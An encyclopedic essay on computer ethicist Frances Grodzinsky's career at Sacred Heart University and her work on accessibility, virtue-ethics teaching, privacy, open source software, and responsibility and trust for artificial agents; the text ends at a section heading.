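# Frances S. Grodzinsky: career and work in computer ethics

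## A computer scientist in ethics: Sacred Heart University and the conferences, 1985 to 2018

Frances S. Grodzinsky is a computer scientist who taught at Sacred Heart University, a Catholic university in Fairfield, Connecticut, from 1985 until she became professor emerita in 2018. Her research is in computer ethics, and much of it concerns what developers, the people who design, build and release software, owe to everyone else. Many philosophers have written on that question, but Grodzinsky came to it as someone who taught future developers to program. *The Practitioner From Within* (1999) argues for teaching virtue ethics to computing students. In it, she wrote that it was her responsibility as a professor of computer science to make them see how serious the moral problems of their field are.

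Computer ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise from making and using computing technology. In August 1991, Southern Connecticut State University hosted a national conference on computing and values. Its separate tracks on teaching, privacy, computer crime, software ownership, access to computers and campus computing policy give an idea of the field's range at the time. The university's *Adaptive Technology table of contents* is an online collection of the conference's papers on access to computers.

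Researchers in the field meet at two conference series. ETHICOMP covers the ethical and social effects of computing. CEPE (Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry) leans toward philosophy and is closely tied to a scholarly society, the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT). The two series overlap enough that in 2015 INSEIT was looking for a host for joint conferences in 2017. INSEIT also gives the field's Weizenbaum Award, which, according to INSEIT's *Weizenbaum Award*, goes to one person every two years for research, service and vision. Grodzinsky won it in 2025.

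### Training and teaching

Grodzinsky took an AB at the University of Rochester in 1967, then an MA (1969) and a PhD (1980) at the University of Illinois. She joined the Sacred Heart faculty in 1985 and a year later finished an MCIS, a master's degree in computing, at the University of New Haven. These dates come from *Frances Grodzinsky*, her Sacred Heart University faculty profile, which also lists the fifteen courses she taught. One is Computer Ethics. The others are computing courses spanning three decades, including COBOL and advanced COBOL, data processing, C, database design, systems analysis, software engineering, networking, human-computer interaction, and a course on compilers and the structure of programming languages that used Forth, C++ and Scheme. In 1990 the university gave her a research grant for a project called *The Anatomy of Programming Languages*.

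She began teaching ethics later than programming. By the time of the 1999 paper, she had worked with computer ethics students for a little over four years, which puts the start around the mid-1990s, roughly a decade after she arrived at Sacred Heart. The university gave her its Faculty Scholarship Award in 1994 and 2007 and a Faculty Excellence Award in 2009.

### The adaptive technology laboratory

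One of Grodzinsky's early ethical projects was a room of adaptive technology, the hardware and software that lets people with disabilities use a computer. Sacred Heart had none in the early 1990s. In *Computer Access for Students with Disabilities*, Grodzinsky (1997) described the students who made her notice. One had arthritis so severe that she could barely type, in a class that was half hands-on work. A visually impaired student needed an assistant to type in his programs and write out his examinations. Two others used wheelchairs that would not fit under the laboratory worktables. The laboratories officially had handicapped access, but she observed that this meant only that a wheelchair could get through the door.

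Computer tools for people with disabilities already existed, and Grodzinsky had heard about them at a conference at Southern Connecticut State University. She went to a workshop in 1992 and then visited the program that Barbara Heinisch, a professor of special education, ran at the university. There she watched a four-year-old with no arms draw pictures on a Macintosh with a head pointer, and a student with low vision read his own history paper through a screen enlarger.

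Paying for the tools took longer. For three years she applied unsuccessfully to foundations, a state program and national education funders. Most told her that a university should already have such equipment. In her view, the law allowed universities to provide much less. The National Science Foundation eventually approved a grant under a program for improving teaching laboratories, after Sacred Heart agreed to match the money. The grant was small, at $28,019 for June 1995 to May 1998 (National Science Foundation, 1995).

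Grodzinsky chose the first purchases to meet the most pressing needs on her campus. The laboratory got two worktables that crank up and down, chairs with adjustable arms and backs, a keyboard that splits in the middle, head pointers, on-screen keyboards, speech input, a program that magnifies text up to twelve times, and word-prediction software for students with learning disabilities. The laboratory ran on the campus network, so students could use the same course software as everyone else. She put it in the university's learning center, in the library basement, because the tutors there knew special education and could match students with the right tools.

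The grant covered only equipment. A few staff and faculty attended a four-hour workshop and then trained their colleagues. A computer science senior with severe dyslexia took an interest in the tools and became the laboratory's technical support. Later the university created a post for a director of students with special needs, and a benefactor made a substantial donation to the laboratory.

Sacred Heart had about 1,800 full-time undergraduates, and the number with a documented disability who needed these services rose from 45 to 105 in two years. The law did not allow the university to seek such students out, so the count depended on who came forward, and a working laboratory gave students a reason to do so. The increase is therefore better evidence that students wanted the services than that disability on campus had doubled.

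Grodzinsky described how the laboratory helped a first-year student with significant learning disabilities. In his first semester, he failed three of the five courses that required papers. The laboratory's staff found that his trouble with the keyboard led him to use very short words and simple sentences, and that he could hardly cut and paste. He learned to use a program that expands abbreviations into words and another that predicts a word from its first letter. He put in many hours and passed all his courses in the second semester. Because this is a single case with no comparison, and he was also getting a good deal of personal attention, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the software.

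### What a university owes its students

Grodzinsky made the moral argument behind the laboratory in *Equity of access* (2000), which began as an ETHICOMP paper and was also published online by Southern Connecticut State University. She took two ideas from the philosopher Philip Brey. The first is user bias, which a computer system has when features of its design work against the interests of some of its users. Grodzinsky extended the idea to the university. Sacred Heart had designed its courses for able-bodied students without learning disabilities, which put other students at a disadvantage.

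Brey's other idea builds on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls held that a society should not unfairly distribute "primary goods", the things anyone needs to carry out a plan of life. Brey argued that access to information by computer was fast becoming a primary good. Grodzinsky agreed, and concluded that a society, and by extension a university, has a moral duty to make sure everyone can get such access.

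Walter Maner, who gave the main address on access at the 1991 conference, would not have accepted this premise. He conceded that there is no basic right to a computer and no primary human need for one, and he thought the question could wait until computers were as necessary to ordinary life as telephones. But he argued that once an institution has handed out computing resources, the people who depend on them can demand at least the minimum their work requires. His example was a computerized office. A university that teaches composition, accounting, biology and chemistry on computers looks much the same, and Grodzinsky pointed out that computer use had become a de facto requirement across the curriculum. So her case for the laboratory holds even if Brey is wrong about primary goods, though the more general duty she assigns to society as a whole depends on his being right.

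She had a practical argument for administrators too. Students with disabilities pay tuition, and next to that revenue the equipment is cheap.

Amy Rubin, reporting for the working group on access at the 1991 conference, had already objected to separate laboratories. She wrote that putting special equipment in one room, while everyone else has computers all over campus, is "separate but equal" and still unfair. In 1997 Grodzinsky was asking for at least one networked, adapted facility per campus, but by 2000 her own students had shown her the limits of that approach. The first-year student who passed his courses still could not use his laptop, because the software he relied on was in the laboratory, and universities were starting to require laptops of all freshmen. The problem was worse in the composition course, which used a system from Gallaudet University that lets deaf students take part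 in class discussion by typing. At Sacred Heart it excluded a student with cerebral palsy, who could manage only short words at the speed of conversation, and another who could not see the screen.

The same paper contains an early version of a complaint she makes at length in her later work. At a then-recent exhibition of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, Grodzinsky found that only two of about a hundred exhibits had anything for people with disabilities. When she or others asked vendors why their products had no adaptive interface, they usually answered that nobody had thought about those users. She called this a serious moral problem and blamed the developers.

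### The Hersher Institute

Sacred Heart also had an ethics institute outside any one department, the Hersher Institute for Applied Ethics, which Kurt B. Hersher, a local businessman and philanthropist, endowed in 1993. Sacred Heart University's *Hersher Institute for Applied Ethics* gives its goal as more ethical reflection throughout the university. Near the end of Grodzinsky's time there, the institute brought in speakers, trained faculty in any discipline to work ethics into their courses, and co-sponsored conferences open to the Fairfield County public, according to Sacred Heart University's *2016-2017 Undergraduate Catalog*. Since 2020 it has also run year-long faculty working groups, including one on artificial intelligence.

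Grodzinsky was one of the institute's two heads in 2015. INSEIT's *CEPE-IACAP 2015* (2015) calls her co-chair, and INSEIT's members' page *Grodzinsky Frances* calls her co-director. As a computer scientist, she was not the obvious choice for the job. Brian Stiltner, a professor of theology and religious studies, directed the institute from 1998 to 2003 and has co-directed it since 2017, according to bepress' *Brian Stiltner*. His present co-director, Christine Susienka, is a philosopher. But the institute's work with faculty fits one of Grodzinsky's concerns. In the 1999 paper, she counted most computer science professors as novices in ethics and said that, ideally, an ethicist and a computer scientist would teach the course together.

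### Conferences and colleagues

Most of Grodzinsky's ties outside Sacred Heart were long-standing ones with the same few institutions. She was a visiting scholar in computer ethics at Swinburne University in Melbourne in 1999. From 2000 to 2016 she held the same title at the Research Center on Computing and Society at Southern Connecticut State University, where she had first seen adaptive technology in use.

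INSEIT's *Frances Grodzinsky is the Winner of the 2025 Weizenbaum Award* (2025) describes her as a founding member of the society. She later sat on its board, and in 2009 she co-chaired the CEPE conference in Corfu with Herman Tavani and Maria Bottis. In June 2015 she and Shannon Vallor were the two keynote speakers when CEPE met jointly with the International Association for Computing and Philosophy at the University of Delaware. Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara University, studies how technology affects the cultivation of virtues, a subject close to Grodzinsky's 1999 paper. The organizers listed topics including the history of computing, robotics, big data and automated warfare.

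Tavani, a professor emeritus of Rivier College, was INSEIT's president from 2008 to 2012. INSEIT's *2019 Weizenbaum award* (2019) credits him with a bibliography that helped establish computer ethics as a discipline in the mid-1990s, a textbook then in its fifth edition, and, with Richard Spinello, the anthology *Readings in CyberEthics*. The anthology includes work by Grodzinsky.

Her other two regular collaborators share her interest in developers. Keith Miller is a professor in the College of Education at the University of Missouri–St. Louis and receives INSEIT's American mail. Marty J. Wolf is, like Grodzinsky, a computer scientist. The three wrote together about artificial agents, which are programs that act on their own and adapt to their surroundings, and she continued to work with both. Sacred Heart University lists a later paper she wrote with Wolf on the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT,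 and a history of AI ethics with Miller among her co-authors.

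## Early work, 1996 to 2007: virtue ethics for computing students, and privacy online

In the late 1990s, a typical computer ethics course gave students with no training in philosophy a short account of a few moral theories, showed them the ethics codes of some companies and professional bodies, and then set them cases. For each case, students worked out what a utilitarian would do (choose the act with the best overall consequences) and what a deontologist would do (act as duty requires). In her 1999 paper, Grodzinsky granted that this method teaches students to examine situations they may meet at work and to argue from a given position. But she objected that it did little to change the students, who saw the utilitarian and the deontologist as somebody else.

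She thought this mattered because she had found "a certain level of amorality" in her classes. Students at her university erased one another's projects from a shared network drive, copied software in the laboratories, handed in plagiarized programs and defamed people by email. It seems unlikely that many of them did so because they lacked an ethical theory.

### Character before cases

Grodzinsky distinguished action-guiding moral theories, such as utilitarianism and deontology, which are about what to do in a given situation, from character-forming theories, which are about what sort of person to be. The main character-forming theory is virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle. Following the philosopher Robert Louden, she considered character more fundamental because knowing what to do takes judgment and perception, which people develop over time, and good character means using them well.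 Aristotle called this ability practical wisdom. Someone without it may know all the theories and still fail to notice a moral problem.

She also argued that consequences are a poor guide to new technology, because nobody knows yet what they will be. A colleague told her about a hospital that had been sending confidential medical data to a wrong email address, and found out because the recipient wrote back to say so. Grodzinsky took this to show how much depends on the character of whoever is using the technology. The example supports her point, though a rule about checking addresses would also have helped.

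Critics of virtue ethics often said that Aristotle's virtues belonged to the Greek city-state. Grodzinsky answered by joining Aristotle to Immanuel Kant, whom textbooks usually present as the philosopher of rules. She relied on Louden's *Morality and Moral Theory* and the philosopher Nancy Sherman's *Making a Necessity of Virtue*. Kant's central principle, the categorical imperative, requires you to act only on a maxim that you could will everyone to act on. Louden reads it as a test that takes judgment to apply, since no principle can by itself pick out what matters in a particular case. Kant also wrote on education and virtue. Aristotle cared about action. He held that a virtuous person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. He wanted laws to train the young, but he did not think anyone could write ethics down as a set of rules.

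Neither philosopher offers a procedure that replaces judgment, and a teacher can draw on both. Grodzinsky said that integrating the two in detail was beyond the paper and beyond her. She needed only enough agreement between them to teach principles and character in the same course.

Her students came from different cultures and religions, so she also needed values they could share. She found them in the work of the philosopher James Moor, who listed life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security as core values that every culture holds to some extent. This is the weakest step in her argument, because the list is mostly of things people want, and even a thief wants resources and security. Moor's account becomes ethical through his further demand that we respect the core values of others, and doing that reliably takes character.

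The "practitioner from within" in her title is someone who works with the moral problems of computing every day and teaches future computer scientists. She contrasted such practitioners with philosophers who theorize from outside, and asked the two groups to talk to each other. The phrase echoes Louden, who wrote that Kant and Aristotle wanted to influence moral practice from within, without governing it from above. Grodzinsky expected that as computers spread, everyone would eventually become a practitioner from within.

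### Heroes, obituaries and aliens

Her students began by naming their own heroes, and the class drew up a profile of the traits they shared. She wanted ordinary people with extraordinary ethics, not saints. One of her examples was Aaron Feuerstein, a businessman who kept paying his workers' salaries and health insurance while he rebuilt after a fire. For a month, students kept weekly journals of every moral issue they came across. They also read obituaries and compared adjectives such as "loving" or "generous" with what the person had done for others.

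Science fiction let students think about technology that did not exist yet. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, for instance, the android Data faces an experiment that would dismantle him, and the question is whether he may refuse. Students also wrote a story presenting their views on ethics and computing to a group of aliens. Grodzinsky liked this exercise because it combined imagination with moral theory.

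Her list of exemplars includes, in a single phrase, a software tester who protests the early release of untested critical software. The software might, for example, control a hospital drug pump, and the manager might want to ship it on Friday. In the usual ethics course, a student playing the utilitarian would weigh harm to patients against the cost of delay, and would find that the chance of failure is unknown because the tests are unfinished. A student playing the deontologist would say that the company could not will that everyone ship untested pumps. Both give good arguments against the release, but neither argument shows whether the same student would object to a manager three years later, with rent to pay.

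Grodzinsky's approach would start with the character the tester needs to do this. She has to be honest about what the tests have not covered, and brave enough to tell someone who can fire her. She also needs the practical wisdom to see that this delay matters, though most do not, and to decide whom to tell first and how far to go if the manager ignores her. In the journal, the student then has to look for times in the past week when he himself noticed something wrong and kept quiet.

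### Testing the argument

Critics often object that virtue ethics gives no guidance on what to do. Suppose, for example, that the pump is meant to replace an older model that is already failing. Two honest and brave testers could disagree about whether to release it, and it would not help to tell them to act as a virtuous person would. They would have to compare the likely harms, or ask what patients and doctors have a right to know, and for that they would need the action-guiding theories.

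Grodzinsky replied that she never meant to drop those theories. Stories can give students moral insights, but she agreed with Louden that students should then use theory and argument to justify their positions. Attention to character, she wrote, does not rule out serious attention to action and adds "one more dimension" to the field. I think this answers the charge, but it weakens her claim early in the paper that character-forming theories are more fundamental than the others, since by the end she presents them as an addition.

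 What remains of the stronger claim is a claim about teaching: that students learn more from a course that starts with character.

Grodzinsky reported that virtue ethics had been "more successful" with her students, based on a little over four years in her own classroom. She gave no comparison class, count of incidents or follow-up with graduates. She had also changed her teaching methods along with the theory. Students who choose their own heroes and write for aliens may pay more attention than students who read a page on Kant, whichever theory the course favors. She taught these students, so her report that they did not take the textbook theories to heart is believable, but whether her own course changed their behavior is unknown.

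Aristotle thought that character comes from long habit, which gives some reason for doubt. Grodzinsky saw the difficulty and wrote that, ideally, children would learn how to behave online when the first computer arrived in their primary school. Universities could then spend their time on policy questions such as privacy.

### Amy Boyer and the duties of strangers

Grodzinsky took up those policy questions with Herman Tavani, the philosopher with whom she later co-chaired the Corfu conference. Their main case was the murder of Amy Boyer, a twenty-year-old from Nashua, New Hampshire. Liam Youens killed her on October 15, 1999, after stalking her through the internet. He had used online search tools to find out where she lived, where she worked and what she drove. He had also built two websites, one with her picture and personal details and another describing his plan to kill her.

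In *Some Ethical Reflections on Cyberstalking* (2002), Grodzinsky and Tavani asked what cyberstalking meant for privacy, for the companies that host websites and for other internet users. They developed the last two questions in a slightly revised version, *Ethical Reflections on Cyberstalking* (2004). They did not consider cyberstalking a new kind of crime, but the internet let a stalker work anonymously, from home, and against several distant victims at once.

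American law placed few duties on the hosting companies. In 1995 a court held the internet provider Prodigy liable for its bulletin board, much as a newspaper would be, because Prodigy advertised that it had editorial control. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act then protected providers from such suits. Grodzinsky and Tavani asked whether a company could still be morally at fault, and they used two arguments that it could.

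Richard Spinello, writing about defamation, separated responsibility from accountability. A provider does not cause what its customers write, so it is not responsible in the strict sense. It is still accountable, meaning that it has to answer for what happened, if it knew about the material and could have acted but did not. Spinello expected it to remove the material promptly, publish a retraction and try in good faith to trace the author. Anton Vedder started from the purpose of liability law, which is mostly to deter future harm. He argued that we cannot sensibly hold an organization responsible for the future if we could never blame it for the past, and that a company can therefore be blamed, as a person can.

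Grodzinsky and Tavani concluded that, if these arguments succeed, it is reasonable to hold the two hosts, Tripod and Geocities, morally accountable, provided they could have limited the harm. Spinello's conditions, however, require that someone first inform the companies, and the essay does not report that anyone did. This makes the conduct of the people who saw the pages more important. Some internet users had viewed Youens's site, and none of them warned Boyer.

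Grodzinsky and Tavani compared these users to the neighbors of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death in New York in 1964. In the account they relied on, thirty-eight neighbors watched and nobody called the police. Later researchers have disputed that account, but Grodzinsky and Tavani's argument does not depend on the number of neighbors. They held that ordinary users should help a person in danger when they can do so without great inconvenience or risk to themselves. They supported this view with the ethic of care, introduced by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, under which people should look after one another even where no rule requires it.

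This is close to what Grodzinsky had wanted from her students. A person who comes across such a page has to see that the threat may be real and feel that it concerns them. Seeing that is harder, because the internet is full of ugly talk that leads to nothing, and the essay gives no advice on telling such talk from a real threat.

Two decades later, Cohen-Almagor and Trottier wrote in *Internet Crime Enabling* (2022) that the Boyer case had led to changes in the law to better protect individual privacy. They put more of the burden on companies that deal in data and recommended that those companies follow a model of corporate social responsibility.

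### Privacy and context

Much of what Youens learned about Boyer was not secret. Her neighbors knew where she lived, and her colleagues knew where she worked. If privacy is only about keeping secrets, it is hard to explain what was wrong with Youens having the same facts. From 2005 on, Grodzinsky and Tavani worked with a theory that handles this better, Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity". Nissenbaum holds that people live in many contexts, each with its own norms about personal information. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a context, and norms of distribution govern where the information may go from there. Breaking either kind of norm violates privacy. On this view, privacy depends on how information moves, and posting an address on a stalker's website can be dangerous even though the neighbors' knowing it is harmless.

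After using the theory on file-sharing networks, Grodzinsky and Tavani (2010) applied it to the "Washingtonienne" affair in *Applying the “Contextual Integrity” Model of Privacy to Personal Blogs*. In 2004 Jessica Cutler, an assistant to a US senator, kept an anonymous online diary about her sexual relationships with several men. She wrote it for three friends and didn't set a password because she thought it would be too much trouble for them. A popular gossip blog found the diary, Cutler lost her job, and one of the men sued her. Grodzinsky and Tavani concluded that Cutler could not reasonably expect privacy for a diary that anyone could open, but that the men could complain because she had passed on details about them without their consent. It would be hard to explain why the same diary violated the men's privacy but not Cutler's with a theory that sorts facts into private and public.

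Nissenbaum herself pointed out a weakness in the theory. It measures a new practice against established norms, so it flags every departure as a problem, and something as new as blogging may have no established norms. She responded in 2010 with a nine-step method. In the early steps, people describe who sends what information to whom, and on what terms, and compare this with existing practice. If the new practice breaks the old norms, that counts against it at first. In the later steps, they consider its moral and political effects and whether it serves the purposes of the context, which can overturn the first conclusion. Grodzinsky had written in 1999 that no procedure replaces judgment, and this one only sets out when people should use it.

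Tavani and Grodzinsky returned to the theory of contextual integrity as technology changed. In 2011 they applied the nine steps to files that people store with Google Docs. In *Responding to some challenges posed by the re-identification of anonymized personal data*, Tavani and Grodzinsky (2019) addressed the problem that analysts can sometimes identify people in a data set even after their names have been removed. They asked whether contextual integrity would work better combined with Dynamic Ethics, a framework by Moor and John Weckert. *Professor Herman Tavani's Home Page* also lists a 2014 paper by Tavani and Grodzinsky on trust, betrayal and whistleblowing in the case of Edward Snowden.

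### Open source and the tester's choices

Whistleblowing had already come up in Grodzinsky's work on software quality. In *Ethical Issues in Open Source Software*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2003) compared commercial software with open source software, such as the operating system Linux, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. Their comparison applies directly to the tester who objects to an early release. A company that announces a release date puts pressure on its developers to cut corners. If one of them thinks the product is unsafe and the managers will not listen, the main recourse is to blow the whistle, at grave risk to career and family. Open source projects release often but have no deadlines, and a developer who distrusts a piece of code can rewrite it and publish a rival version.

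Publishing a rival version, known as forking, also has drawbacks. It splits the developers between two projects and can damage reputations in a community where reputation is the main reward. But it gives the dissenter a chance to prove the point in public. Character matters in both settings, though the commercial tester needs much more courage.

Grodzinsky and colleagues said that whether open source software was any better was an empirical question, and they offered evidence they admitted was anecdotal. In August 2002, 63% of web servers ran Apache, a free open source program with commercial competitors. They did not accept that Windows was good just because some 90% of home computers ran it, but they gave Apache's popularity more weight because the people who choose web servers are mostly professionals who can judge quality.

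They were more confident about accountability. Nissenbaum had described a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a product that nobody answers for its failures. They argued that in open source people can see who wrote which part, and that other developers will reject irresponsible code. This makes developers answer to one another, which falls short of answering to the public. Most of the licenses offer the software "as is" and disclaim liability. Nissenbaum had also warned about ownership without liability, and the three authors replied that open source has no owner in the usual sense. Even so, a user harmed by the software has nobody to turn to.

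Don Gotterbarn, who writes on professional ethics in computing, also worried that open source developers give up control of their work and so cannot withdraw it from someone who puts it to a morally objectionable use. Grodzinsky and her colleagues thought that policing such uses was too much to ask of developers. They argued that the maker of an operating system cannot know what every user will do with it or judge each customer, and they knew of no commercial vendor that tried. The argument is strongest for such general-purpose tools, and weaker where a developer can easily foresee the misuse.

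They also advised universities to have computing students work with both kinds of software and learn to evaluate them, which means reading source code. In their view, a vendor that refuses to show its code interferes with the university's duty to teach. Departments that take money from software companies should make sure it does not affect what they owe their students, and a class that builds free software for a local charity should ask who will maintain it after the semester ends.

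In *Ethical Interest in Free and Open Source Software*, Grodzinsky and Wolf (2008) returned to quality and to developers' autonomy and professional responsibilities. In *Free, Source-Code-Available, or Proprietary*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2009) made a utilitarian case for encouraging both free and proprietary software. They held that the right choice can depend on the category of software, and that when society starts to use a category differently, someone has to redo the ethical analysis.

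## 2008 to 2012: who answers for an artificial agent, and when it deserves trust

Gotterbarn worried that open source developers lose control of their work once other people have it. Developers can also lose control of software that changes itself, and from 2008 Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf worked on that problem. They began by disagreeing with Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which argued that some programs are moral agents, able to do good or evil in their own right.

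Floridi and Sanders hold that a system must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable to count as an agent. It is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. It does not need free will, feelings or any mental states. Whether a system meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features one chooses to describe it by. They call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold, which for software can be a number, and evil if any action violates it.

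Floridi and Sanders called such an agent accountable for what it does, but not responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains this with their comparison to dogs. We correct or punish a dog that wrecks a sofa without thinking it morally responsible, and we can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Floridi and Sanders counted it as an advantage that people would no longer have to find a human to blame in every case. Spinello had used the same distinction for a different purpose, to argue that web hosts should answer for their customers' pages.

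### Who may change the table

*The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, the 2008 reply by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, kept the idea of levels of abstraction and compared two of them, the user's view (LoA1) and the designer's (LoA2). At LoA2, every detail of the computation is open to inspection, and the agent is a mathematical function. The function maps the current state, including any new input from outside or from the clock, to a new state, part of which the user can see. A designer can write this function as a table, and the paper's argument depends on who may change the table.

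Here is an invented example, a hospital pump that gives a painkiller when the patient presses a button.

| State | What happens | Dose | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First press in an hour | 1 unit | Low |
| Low | Another press within the hour | 1 unit | High |
| Low | An hour without a press | None | Low |
| High | Any press | 2 units | High |
| High | An hour without a press | None | Low |

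Suppose first that the table cannot change. The nurse sees a pump that starts with 1 unit, goes up to 2 for a patient who keeps pressing, and comes down again while he sleeps. It responds to him, changes without anyone touching it, and seems to have learned how much he needs, so at her level of abstraction it meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. The designer sees a table of five rows, in which the same press brings 2 units instead of 1 because the pump is in a different state, though no rule has changed. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf concluded that an agent like this is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behavior. If 2 units is too much for a small patient, the designer is responsible for that dose, having written the fourth row of the table.

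The table becomes modifiable if the pump can change the dose in the fourth row and nothing else. The pump uses the pain scores that nurses type in to choose a dose from 1 to 3 units, in half-unit steps. After a week the row might read 2.5, a number nobody at the company picked. But the designer decided which number could change and how far, and can test all five possible tables before selling any pumps.

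With a fully modifiable table, the pump can rewrite any row, add rows and remove the limit of 3 units. If pain scores fall as doses rise, partly because heavily sedated patients do not complain, the pump might rewrite its first row to give 4 units at the first press, a change that no person wrote or expected. The pump now changes its own rules even at the designer's level.

For such agents, the 2008 paper uses the terms learning\* and intentionality\*, with asterisks to distinguish them from the human versions. Learning can mean taking in facts, taking in new processes or discovering new processes. The pump with one adjustable dose learns facts about its patients, and the pump that rewrites everything has discovered a new way of dosing them. Grodzinsky and colleagues argued that even if an agent had both capacities and met every condition for moral agency, its designer would keep strong moral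 responsibility. An agent becomes harder to predict as it learns more, and they took this as a reason for the designer to be more careful. Even if the pump arrived at 4 units by itself, the designer chose to send hospitals a pump that could do so.

Andreas Matthias had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in 2004. He wrote of a growing "responsibility gap", because the less people can control a machine, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's answer is convincing where the designer had a real alternative, as she did here in the pump with one adjustable dose. It shows that she is responsible for taking the risk, but it is less clear that she is responsible for the 4 units as if she had typed the number herself. The step down from "full" to "strong" responsibility seems to allow for that difference. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial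 Agents* supports them on the main point. If agents for which nobody can fairly answer ever reach the public, it will be because people decided to release them.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who also opposed Floridi and Sanders, objected that calling software a moral agent draws attention away from the people who build and use it. If a medical pump harms a patient, deleting its software protects future patients, but someone still has to make amends to the patient who was harmed.

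The claim that a pump with a fixed table is not a moral agent is easier to attack, because one could say that a human being, described in enough physical detail, is also a very large table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä exclude machines for a different reason. They argue that a computer's capacities come from engineering and programming, which undermines the autonomy that moral agency requires. If they are right, no artificial agent is a moral agent, whatever table it has.

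Philosophers of free will have long argued over "design cases", thought experiments about a person whose character somebody else planned in advance. The main replies to those cases can also apply to machines, and each leaves some way to build a responsible agent, though some make it much harder than others. So having a designer does not by itself prevent an agent from being responsible. This argument does not remove the designer's own responsibility, provided that two parties can be responsible for the same act.

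### A developer's model of trust

A hospital deciding whether to buy the pump needs to know whether to trust it, even if philosophers still disagree about moral agency. In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust: "Would You Buy a Used Car from This ..."*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) examined trust from the perspective of the people who design, build and release an agent, because most research had looked only at the agent and the humans it meets.

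They took six principles from the work of the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo:

1. Trust is a relation between a trustor and a trustee, and either may be human or artificial.
2. The trustor decides to delegate to the trustee something that matters for reaching a goal.
3. Trust involves risk. The less the trustor knows about the trustee, the higher the risk and the more trust it takes.
4. The trustor expects to gain.
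5. The trustee may or may not know that the trustor trusts it.
6. Good outcomes encourage the trustor to go on trusting.

In a program, a "decision" may be just an if-then statement. The three authors were interested in behavior that looks like trust to an outside observer, and did not claim that software experiences trust.

The model borrows from object-oriented programming, in which specific classes inherit the features of a general class. The six principles belong to the general class. Three choices with two options each (who trusts, who is trusted, and whether they meet physically or electronically) then give eight specific kinds of trust.

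| Who trusts whom | In physical presence | Electronically |
|---|---|---|
| Human trusts human | Traditional face-to-face trust | People who deal with each other online |
| Human trusts agent | A person and a robot in the same room | A person and a web bot |
| Agent trusts human | A robot and a person beside it | A shopping program and an online seller |
| Agent trusts agent | Two robots, perhaps using sign language | Two web bots |

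Most writing on trust is about the top left cell, and even within that cell context makes a great difference. The model puts a three-year-old who trusts her mother to feed her in the same cell as a forty-year-old who trusts her employer to pay her. Developers therefore also have to describe the social and technical setting of each relationship, and the model includes two questions to help them do this but no method.

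The paper's main example of people trusting programs is robots.txt, a small text file in which a website's owner asks search bots to leave certain pages alone. Compliance is voluntary. In 2007 Sun and colleagues found the file on more than 38% of the websites they examined, and they later reported 2.2 million such files. Grodzinsky and colleagues called this an enormous demonstration of human trust in artificial agents. The numbers alone are weaker evidence of trust than that, because adding the file takes almost no effort and an owner might do it with little hope that bots will comply. Stronger evidence is that some owners tried to shame the people who deployed bots that disregarded the file. They would have had little reason to do so if they had expected bots to ignore it.

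### What the developer has to get right

Researchers had linked trust between humans to benevolence, honesty, competence and predictability. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf kept predictability and turned competence into reliability. They thought benevolence and honesty mattered more in the designer than in the agent, and replaced them with identity and transparency. They also added measurement and testing, making a list of six attributes that developers must address.

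Software becomes less reliable as it grows more complex, and making an agent more human-like usually adds complexity. Transparency means that people can find out how an agent reaches its decisions. Grodzinsky and her co-authors imagined an agent that refuses someone a loan based on data from a deep recession, using a neural network whose analysis nobody can explain. They wanted people at least to be able to trace a disputed decision afterwards. If a company's method is a trade secret, it could show the details to a regulator.

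An artificial agent that has to trust others needs a way to measure trustworthiness. A program that buys goods online, for example, should consider the seller's reliability as well as the price. Its developer has to spell out what counts as a sign of reliability, which people seldom have to do when they trust someone. A careless choice of signs would be unfair to honest sellers.

The other three attributes are all harder to secure when an agent can rewrite itself. Humans mostly change slowly, but a program can change dramatically several times during one conversation. A user may not know that the agent she dealt with last week is now effectively a different one, so Grodzinsky and her coauthors asked whether developers should tell her. Developers also can't test every version that might arise after release.

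Taddeo had proposed measuring an agent's trustworthiness by its rate of success and trusting it if that rate is above a chosen threshold. This is difficult when the agent can change its own rules. Suppose a program that books business trips has booked 47 of 50 correctly, or 94%, and the company's threshold is 90%. If the program is fixed and the trips are alike, this record is rough evidence of its reliability, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%. But if the program then rewrites its booking rules overnight, the company has no record of how the new rules perform. A program that does this every twenty trips will never complete fifty bookings under the same rules.

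If the program had already rewritten itself a dozen times during the fifty trips, its record would give some reason to think that its rewrites are usually harmless. But a later rewrite could still make it unreliable, and the company would find out only after employees were stranded.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf concluded that they would rather have agents be "boringly predictable" than as adaptable as people. They wrote that in almost all situations, the duty to public safety should restrict developers' use of self-modifying code and limit their use of neural networks. These restrictions are distinct because a neural network that stops learning before release cannot rewrite itself. In the terms of the 2008 paper, its table is unmodifiable. Such a network can be tested and versioned like other software, but it may be impossible to explain why it gave a particular answer.

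### Trust or reliance

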